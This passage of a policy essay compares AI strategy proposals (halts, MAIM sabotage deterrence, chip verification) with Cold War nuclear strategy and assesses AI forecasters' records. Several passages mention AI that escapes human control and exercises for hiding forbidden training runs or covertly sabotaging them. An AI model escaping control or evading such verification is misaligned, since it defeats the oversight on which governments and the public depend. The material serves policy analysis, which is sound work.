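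Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay from the same team, acknowledges that whether the necessary conditions exist today is "a separate question". As evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously, the paper cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so concern in Washington has also fallen.

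The models do weaken the claim that rivals *must* race, because in them the choice depends on what leaders believe about the risk and about each other. Some evidence on the second point is encouraging. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no real race to AGI in 2025, when governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading AI models were open to anyone. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no public sign that China was trying to beat America to superintelligence.

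### What the Baruch Plan tested

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. The authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. The talks had stalled by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

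All the realist objections applied. Moscow would have had to trust Washington to disarm later, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, and foreign inspectors would have opened up the Soviet Union, whose main protection was how little its enemies knew about it. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for international control of AI to face some of the same obstacles.

But Soviet leaders had no reason to fear that a bomb would act on its own against them. In the illustration, this corresponds to a disaster risk close to zero, where racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The plan's failure is therefore only weak evidence about rivals who fear the weapon itself, though it is strong evidence about rivals who want a weapon they expect to control. A halt would also be easier now in one respect, because nobody has a superintelligence to give up and so neither side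 would have to disarm before the other.

Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that fear alone would bring governments to an agreement, though a frightening accident might persuade them that the danger is real. He finds it far from obvious that the Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack made governments much more open to arms control. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is better evidence that fear can help, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. They left out underground tests because these were hard to verify without inspectors on the ground.

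### What inspectors could check

An agreement to halt AI would have a similar advantage. Giant data centres are hard to hide, so a government that admitted to having one would tell its rivals little they did not already know. Katzke and Futerman propose adding whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The hard part is finding out what a chip has been used for without copying the model or data on it. A device that reported only whether the chip's use had followed the rules would largely solve Coe and Vaynman's problem, but such secure devices were still years away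 when Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty.

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal anything about hidden ones. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms and training spread over many sites would also make control harder. Verification looks most promising for a halt that lasts some years and begins while dangerous training still needs large, visible sites.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

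The United States and China moved closer on AI in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" that Washington had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

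The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Two years earlier, both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi had included a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

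None of this limits the training of AI. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also almost impossible to verify, because the evidence would be inside command systems that neither country could let the other examine. But the contacts show that the rivals can discuss the danger at the highest level and that both want to be seen as keeping control. The incident channel resembles one of the early steps in MIRI's plan for a halt, so it is a small but real start. It requires much less trust than a halt would, because either government can use it to explain an accident without opening a data centre to the other.

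## The civilian outsiders who founded nuclear strategy

The deterrence theory that Mazarr and others use to criticise MAIM is largely the work of civilians who had never held a military command. In the 1940s and 1950s they told professional soldiers how to think about nuclear weapons, and many eventually listened. In *Escape from Escalation*, the British MP Julian Critchley (1962) described "a new breed of civilians" with great influence on American defence policy. A computer scientist with a plan for superintelligence can fairly cite these civilians as a precedent.

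### Four civilians

Bernard Brodie came closest to being a conventional expert. He trained at the University of Chicago and wrote about naval strategy before turning to the atomic bomb. In 1946 he argued that armed forces, which had so far existed mainly to win wars, would from then on have to exist mainly to prevent them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes this line in a discussion of AI. Brodie joined RAND in 1951.

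Albert Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory, and then worked for a company that tried and failed to mass-produce prefabricated houses. He came to RAND as a part-time consultant in 1951, when that company was folding.

Herman Kahn, a physicist, spent more than a decade at RAND. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) compared possible nuclear wars by how many millions would die and how long the survivors would need to recover. Thomas Schelling was an economist who had worked on American aid to Europe after World War II. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he treated deterrence as a kind of bargaining between enemies who both want to avoid the worst outcome.

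So three of the four came from outside the study of war altogether. Wohlstetter produced the best evidence that such people could be useful.

### Where to put the bombers

The fullest account of Wohlstetter's work is in Zarate and Sokolski (2009), *Nuclear Heuristics*. It is favorable to him, because he, his colleagues and his students wrote most of the book.

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, offered Wohlstetter the Air Force's question of how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew America's nuclear bombers, should base itself overseas. Most of its bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States and return without help. In a crisis, the Air Force planned to move them from about 30 American bases to about 70 sites abroad, half of them large operating bases and half refuelling stops. For 1952 alone, Congress had voted $3.5 billion for bases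 at home and overseas.

Wohlstetter worked with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), they compared possible bases by their distances to the targets, to the best places to enter Soviet defences, to their sources of supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack them. They worked out how these distances together affected the costs of supplying the bombers and extending their range, as well as losses in the air and on the ground.

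The fourth distance changed the problem because a base close to the Soviet Union was also easy for Soviet bombers to reach. Overseas bases still had an advantage if the force survived, because the same force might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes from them in a given period. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) considered whether this difference mattered.

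The team deliberately made assumptions that favoured the Air Force's plan, so that nobody could dismiss the result as too pessimistic. By Wohlstetter's later account, they showed that as few as 30 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could devastate the force, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400, many of them much larger.

In March 1953 the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using simple overseas airfields only for refuelling, which was cheaper and safer. Many officers resisted, so the team gave more than 90 briefings to military audiences. An Air Staff committee with members from plans, logistics and operations spent months checking the work. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) cites the committee's September 1953 report.

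Zarate says the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion by late 1953, while Rowen dates its acceptance and the first steps to carry it out to the end of 1955. The final report, in April 1954, already called the old plan the "formerly programmed" system. The study probably deserves much of the credit, but not all, because the Air Force was also developing aerial refuelling and a longer-range bomber, the B-52, which would both have reduced its need for large bases abroad.

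In a 1956 study, Wohlstetter's team found that the bases in the United States were vulnerable too. They proposed some fifty remedies, which would cost about 5% of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence. They also introduced the distinction between a first strike and a second strike, and most later thinking about nuclear stability relies on it.

One of the remedies was a "fail-safe" rule. After an uncertain warning, bombers would take off but turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. The alternative was to send them towards their targets and call them back by radio if the warning proved false. When SAC tried a recall in an exercise in autumn 1957, the message reached the ten aircraft only after they had carried out their simulated attacks. By the following spring, SAC had adopted the fail-safe rule.

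### Clever, but about what?

P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate, was an awkward critic for RAND because he had helped invent its methods. *Scientists At War*, a 1983 American Heritage essay by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes Blackett's wartime work on attacks against German submarines. British aircraft were setting their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, the depth an average submarine could reach before the attack. Blackett's group noticed that pilots could no longer locate a submarine that had dived that deep. They recommended 25 feet, to hit the submarines that had spotted the aircraft late, and sinkings and damage rose sharply.

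Blackett thought the nuclear balance was much more stable than Wohlstetter did. In 1962 he wrote that Wohlstetter had "neither thought very deeply or imaginatively about the consequences" of nuclear war if he believed that Soviet leaders might sanely start one. Wohlstetter replied in a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, complaining that Blackett was now settling such military questions without operational data, which Blackett himself had once called absurd.

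Wohlstetter had the better argument about whether SAC's bombers could survive an attack, because he had done the analysis. But data about airfields could not settle whether Moscow would ever order one. On that question, Wohlstetter cited Japan's desperate gamble at Pearl Harbor, the precedent that Mueller now applies to AI. The Soviet attack never came, which fits Blackett's view but also fits the view that better-protected bombers deterred it. The protection cost 5% of SAC's budget, which was reasonable for insurance whichever view was right.

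Other critics objected more broadly. The political theorist Philip Green argued in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* that unverified theories were entering policy. In his history *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981), Lawrence Freedman concluded that strategists kept returning to the same few ideas and never found a convincing way to use nuclear weapons against an enemy who could reply in kind. Kaplan thought that calculation had begun as an honest attempt to impose order and had become dogma. He wrote that "in the end, chaos still prevailed", and that officials shrank from the theories whenever they considered applying them in a real crisis.

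The historian Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles*, doubts that most of these thinkers had much influence. In his view, the ones who mattered understood politics, while many of the others at best supplied reasons for what politicians had already decided. Kaplan's essay gives a good example from 1952, when Brodie, Hitch and the physicist Ernst Plesset briefed senior officials on the hydrogen bomb. They had calculated that 55 of these bombs could kill 35 million people in Soviet cities, and Brodie concluded that bombing the Soviet Union could no longer serve any rational purpose. Few in the audience absorbed this conclusion, but many liked his other suggestion, that the bomb could stop the Red Army on the battlefield, and the briefings helped build support for making the bomb.

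The basing study is a partial exception, since it changed a plan that already had funding and powerful backers. But it answered a narrow question that the Air Force had asked. The larger theories of how to fight or threaten nuclear war have a much weaker record, and the AI strategies are more like those theories than like the basing study.

### The conditions behind the success

Four conditions helped Wohlstetter's team, and AI strategists only partly meet them. Neither community seems to have published this comparison in detail, so it is an inference from the two histories.

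The first condition was access to operational data. According to Kaplan, RAND's staff could not get clearances for atomic secrets until 1947, when General Curtis LeMay pressured the Atomic Energy Commission. Wohlstetter later saw real deployments and war plans. People without such access could be badly wrong. Most participants at a 1957 Princeton conference incorrectly thought it reasonable to assume that a third of SAC's striking force was in the air at all times.

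The important secrets about AI are split between laboratories, which know what their unreleased models can do, and governments, which know what their spies and hackers can do. Aschenbrenner had seen the inside of one laboratory, but neither his essay nor the MAIM papers draw on classified war plans. MAIM depends on whether a state could ruin a rival's training run and keep doing so. Both sides of that argument have had to rely on public evidence, as have the security scholars in their published papers.

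Wohlstetter's sponsor, the Air Force, could also test his claims, for example by flying an exercise to find out whether a recall order arrived in time. An AI company or a government could test parts of the AI strategies in a similar way. It could have one team hide a forbidden training run in a real data centre while another tried to find it, which would test a central claim of MIRI's draft treaty. It could also let friendly hackers try to spoil a training run without being noticed. No experiment of this kind could show whether Beijing would back down after an attack, but SAC could not test Soviet intentions either, and Wohlstetter made progress by finding a part of the problem that did not depend on those intentions.

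The third condition was time for criticism before publication. RAND began with $10 million, enough to work for several years without pressure to show early results. Wohlstetter's team had its main findings by the start of 1952 and spent another fifteen months checking them. Wohlstetter and Hoffman marked *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) for use inside RAND only and called it a first, "somewhat primitive" look at the missile threat. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked more than 30 colleagues, including Brodie and Schelling, for criticism and advice.

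The AI strategists have received plenty of criticism, but most of what is on record came after publication. Hendrycks and Khoja revised MAIM after its critics had replied, and MIRI has published several versions of its treaty. This process is more open than RAND's and includes critics whom a secret project would exclude. But by the time the criticism arrives, the strategists have already urged officials to adopt the plan. Wohlstetter, by contrast, spent years persuading hostile specialists before he took his case to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958).

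Finally, nobody had experience of fighting a nuclear war. Alain Enthoven, a RAND economist who moved to the Pentagon, reportedly told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Nobody has experience of superintelligence either. But AI strategists' plans also depend on how governments respond to sabotage, broken treaties and rising rivals, and there is a long historical record of such responses.

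The precedent is therefore a good reason to listen to outsiders. It offers less support for a national strategy that a few people wrote without classified data, a sponsor to test it, or long criticism beforehand.

### Or are they the atomic scientists?

The scientists who built the bomb may be a closer match for AI researchers. They knew the technology firsthand, feared its effects, and tried to persuade governments to control it. In June 1945 a group at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the Secretary of War the Franck Report, which warned of surprise nuclear attacks on American cities. Its principal author, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), was Eugene Rabinowitch, who became the Bulletin's founding editor. According to an article on Portside, the Chicago scientists wanted to show Japan the bomb's power and let it surrender before an attack. After the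 war, many of them campaigned for international control of atomic energy, the aim of the failed Baruch Plan.

Some writers have already made this comparison. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares people at AI laboratories with earlier scientists who faced that question. In another article, the Bulletin calls nuclear weapons the "obvious analogue" for AI and notes that the head of OpenAI has suggested a regulator for AI like the one for nuclear power.

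The atomic scientists were often good at forecasting the technology, but their political forecasts were worse. In 1945 the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate that bombs a thousand times as powerful were almost certain, perhaps within five years and perhaps within fifteen. The first hydrogen bomb, seven years later, was about 600 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Many of the scientists also said the world had to choose between world government and annihilation, or "one world or none", but so far neither has happened.

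The atomic scientists also disagreed about what to do, as AI researchers do now. Yudkowsky resembles the scientists who wanted international control. Aschenbrenner is more like Edward Teller, the physicist who lobbied the Air Force and Congress for the hydrogen bomb and a second weapons laboratory. Hendrycks is harder to place, because he shares the scientists' alarm but uses the RAND strategists' language.

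On this reading, today's security scholars are the true heirs of the RAND outsiders. Several of MAIM's leading critics work at RAND, and Frelinger and Mueller's plan to ride out the arrival of AGI applies Wohlstetter's main idea to a new technology. This too is an inference, and the similarity is only partial, because the scholars' published papers rely more on history, theory and games than on the operational detail that made the basing study convincing.

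The early nuclear debate is also a warning to the scholars. In his letter to Howard, Wohlstetter gave much credit to the economist Jacob Viner, who noticed within months of Hiroshima that the physicists were contradicting themselves. They said that striking first would be a huge advantage, but also that bombs were useful only against cities. If so, Viner asked, what difference would it make whether a country lost its cities at nine in the morning or at noon, since the country struck first could still retaliate? He concluded that the bomb might keep the peace.

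His logic was sound, but he had accepted the physicists' assumption that bombs would always be too scarce to use on anything smaller than a city. The government paid more for uranium, prospectors found more of it, and soon there were enough bombs for airfields as well. A surprise attack could then destroy the means of retaliation, the danger Wohlstetter's team later measured. A scholar who judges AI strategy on the assumption that AGI is decades away takes a similar risk.

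## Whose judgement to trust on which question

No president or member of Congress can be an expert in everything these strategies depend on. One option is to trust AI forecasters on what future systems will do and when, and strategists on how governments will respond. History offers some support for this division. The atomic scientists forecast bombs better than politics, and Aschenbrenner's scorecard shows the same pattern. But the division works only if each community knows its own subject better than the other does, and if the questions can be separated.

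### What an outsider can judge

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between specialists who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the specialists' arguments, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past records.

A layperson usually can't check a technical premise but can notice when one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to its own. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as an indirect sign of knowledge. Neither community wins on this test. Hendrycks and Khoja answered most of MAIM's critics but not Mazarr's point that whoever finishes first could block the attack. Ding answered several reviewers of his book but not the two who asked whether AI might spread itself.

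Counting how many experts hold a view can mislead, because they may not have reached it independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his credibility. Some of MAIM's critics had read one another, and the forecasters have the same problem. In November 2026 two widely read posts suggested that superhuman AI might be about a year away. They were Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Both rely on one METR investigation of Anthropic. Cotra works at METR and thanks two of the other post's authors for their comments. The posts may well be right, but they are closer to one independent source than to two.

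Credentials don't help much either, because nobody has a qualification in superintelligence. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and test models, and one in international relations shows that someone has studied how states behaved in the past.

Both sides also have a stake in being believed. AI companies gain when investors believe that their product will soon transform the world. Ding complains in ChinAI that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic's geopolitical claims now work there or hope to. Strategists have a less obvious stake, because a technology that made deterrence theory obsolete would also make their expertise less valuable. These motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't make it false.

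### Talking like an insider

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do the work of a field from people who can't but can discuss it as well as practitioners do. They call the second ability interactional expertise and think people acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. Collins spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves. In one test, other physicists read his written answers to technical questions beside those of a real specialist, and most could not tell which were his.

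Several people in this dispute are partly fluent in the other side's field. Ding has years of experience in AI governance. Hendrycks uses the language of deterrence well, though he and Khoja write "preemption" where a strategist would say "prevention". Fearon was just as helpful in admitting that he had no considered views on AI with aims of its own.

Collins's test would be easy to repeat here. Retired nuclear planners could put written questions to an AI forecaster and a deterrence scholar, and AI engineers could then question the same pair about training runs. Anyone who passed both tests would be a good person to ask which claims in each field are controversial. Passing would not show that their predictions were sound, and nobody has practical experience of superintelligence.

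### Who gets feedback

Daniel Kahneman showed how badly experts' intuitions can fail, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuitions worked very well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman himself did not meet them when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained sure that he could tell who would do well.

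AI forecasters get frequent feedback on their predictions about the near future, because companies keep releasing models and testers keep scoring them. They have had none on their predictions about an intelligence explosion or an AI that permanently escapes control. Strategists get little feedback on any of their judgements, because crises between nuclear powers are rare and, when no attack comes, nobody can be sure that deterrence was the reason. So neither community's intuitions deserve much weight on the questions that matter most. The lack of feedback is less damaging to an argument that others can check step by step, such as Fearon's about the difficulty of a disarming strike.

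The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. The experts did little better than well-read amateurs and worse than crude extrapolation. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who combined several. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites the finding about extrapolation but argues that AI experts might do better because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

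Tetlock's results weaken the case for trusting strategists to predict how states will behave. A scholar of deterrence may be only slightly better than a thoughtful engineer at predicting what Beijing will do. The scholar's advantage is knowing what states have done in similar positions, and how often. Superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments about world politics, may have a better claim than either community to be trusted on how a government will behave in the next year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stayed accurate over several years.

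### A worked example

Suppose forecasters and strategists both estimate the chance that superintelligence lets one country disarm a nuclear rival. All the figures here are invented.

| | Chance of a fast recursion | Chance of a disarming capability if it happens | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Strategists | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Recursion from forecasters, disarming from strategists | 60% | 10% | 6% |

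Neither community holds the 6% view, and it is far below the average of their estimates, 42% and 0.5%, which is about 21%. The average gives half its weight to AI researchers' opinions about hunting submarines and half to political scientists' opinions about automated research. Dividing the question is attractive because it discards both opinions.

Combining the two estimates is reliable only if both groups define recursion the same way, and they may not. Strategists who think a fast recursion very unlikely have had little reason to imagine one in detail, and may have been picturing something only a little better than current AI when they gave their 10%. Asked about a system that did ten years of research in one year, they might say 30%, which would raise the combined figure to 18%. The forecasters' 60% could also include recursions that merely double the pace of research. If only half of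 that 60% covered recursions as fast as the one the strategists were now imagining, the combined figure would fall to 9%, plus a little for the milder cases.

### Where the division leaks

Strategists' conclusions often depend on technical forecasts. Mazarr can do without threats of sabotage because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. In her volume with colleagues, Kreps assumes, without a source or an argument, that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and her fear of a long and murky wait depends on that assumption. A reader can accept her view of how rivals misjudge each other and still reject her timeline.

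A survey of 350 foreign policy experts shows the same thing on a larger scale. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the split probably arises because the first group expects progress to keep requiring more data and computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced models cheap. The experts' answers to this question were therefore probably based on their guesses about engineering.

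Forecasters rely just as much on political judgements. Lifland and colleagues say that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. For their dates, they also assume that no government or company will deliberately slow AI down by much. Delaney, though an AI governance researcher, estimated MAIM's chances by multiplying three percentages that all concern what Beijing and Washington would believe or do. Delaney treats the three as largely independent but notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected America to hit back.

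### How the forecasts have done

AI forecasters' records are easier to check than strategists' because forecasters more often attach dates and probabilities to their claims. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 specialists and superforecasters. It scored the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute also runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later round. The table adds a forecast by Brundage and one by the AI Futures Project.

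| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 8.6% from experts, 2.3% from superforecasters | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI is "likely" superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025 (Brundage) | 2025 | Had not happened |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027: 10% from experts | Aug–Sept 2025 | Two solved by November 2026 |
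| By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success (experts' median) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI makes progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026: under 4% in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model | August 2026 | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 |

Brundage was too early. In April 2026 the best AI on METR's test could reliably complete only software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already found that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps. In mathematics, though, Brundage was wrong by only about a year. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the flow of fluids,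 in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers. The proof passed the checks described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Brundage also expected AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025, and Mythos Preview appeared four months later. Brundage's main forecast is not due until the end of 2027.

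An event that forecasters rate at 10% should happen one time in ten, so the mathematics result does not prove that LEAP's experts were careless. Some had given low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Others thought the problems needed a kind of creativity that current AI lacked. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so technical knowledge gave no visible advantage on this question.

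AI moved faster than forecasters expected on most of these questions. People in the same 2022 tournament overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters in the tournament, much like Tetlock's political experts, failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend.

Ding's joke that AGI is always two years away does not fit the surveys, though it fits what he has heard in governance circles. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within about 45 years, by the early 2060s, and the 2023 survey put a similar milestone at 2047. If AGI were always two years away, the predicted date would move one year later every year, but the date in the surveys moved about 14 years earlier in seven years.

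Individual forecasters have been less steady. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), they mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change. Less than three months later, their team concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

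METR's report was the main reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their figure of 1.7 from these numbers. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up of 1.3 would be much less dramatic. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a number that could be proved wrong, but after being so surprised, they should not be very confident in their next forecast.

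LEAP's spring 2026 panel expected much slower progress. LEAP asked when most panellists would agree that AI could outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both within Kreps's window of about 2040 to 2055. So a president who defers to "the AI experts" still has to choose between experts who say 2027 and experts who say 2050. The panel answered before METR's report, and events nearly overtook its short-range forecast while the survey was still open. Those are good reasons to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but they do not establish that it will arrive by 2027.

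### From mathematics to war

None of these records shows who is right about strategy. The tournament's organisers found no significant correlation between how accurately people forecast short-run events and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable test for AI, because a computer can check every step of a proof and no opponent is trying to prevent a solution. AI research has some of these advantages, since a laboratory can quickly test whether a change to a model improves its scores. Submarine hunting has almost none of them, because the sea is noisy and the submarine's crew is trying to hide. This year's results are therefore a reason to raise the first figure in the worked example, the chance of a fast recursion, much more than the second.

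Strategists have published fewer forecasts that can be scored. For example, Burdette and Demelash judge that a preventive war over AI is unlikely, but a war would not disprove that estimate, and peace next year would barely test it. So the strategists' lack of recorded errors is not evidence that they have better judgement.

### Writing together

If the questions can't be separated, the two communities could answer them together. Wohlstetter's team at RAND, which combined mathematical logic, economics and engineering, changed how America based its bombers. Some AI strategists already work this way. Rendall and colleagues, an international relations scholar and two philosophers, add to the philosophers' earlier case against racing the old idea that when states grow unevenly, the one falling behind becomes afraid. They also argue that scholars of international relations have mostly studied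 narrow AI, and that an analysis which leaves out loss of control is "drastically incomplete". The collaboration made the argument richer, but the two philosophers had already opposed a race, so the paper is poor evidence that working together changes minds.

Kahneman and Klein's joint paper is a better example, because they expected to disagree. They found that they could usually agree, and that their sharpest remaining differences were "emotional rather than intellectual". No leading advocate of MAIM has yet written a similar paper with Mazarr or Fearon.

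There is only modest evidence that argument has changed anyone's position. Hendrycks and Khoja adjusted their proposal after criticism but did not abandon it. The 2022 tournament offered participants money for persuading one another, but few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Events seem to persuade people more. In the summer of 2025, the most common answer among LEAP's superforecasters was that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as credit cards, a "technology of the decade". By the following spring, their most common answer was a "technology of the century", like electricity.

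Mixed groups do agree on some things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people from government, universities, industry and national security. They thought AGI forecasts had been unreliable, though several noted that the predicted dates kept getting closer. They agreed on steps that make sense whenever AGI arrives, such as testing advanced systems and planning for emergencies. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, supported the project, but these steps would also suit people who oppose a ban. This agreement helps a government decide what to fund now, but not whether to halt AI or threaten a rival's data centres, because those choices depend on the date.

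A mixed team may therefore be most useful for writing the questions. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen in particular hypothetical scenarios. Deterrence scholars could answer similar questions. AI researchers would first describe one system in detail, including how fast it does research, how many copies can run and what it cannot yet build. The scholars would then estimate how Beijing or Washington would react to that system, even if they thought it would never exist. They could also put probabilities on nearer events, such as whether either government will publicly threaten a foreign data centre by the end of 2027, to start building a forecasting record like the one AI forecasters already have.
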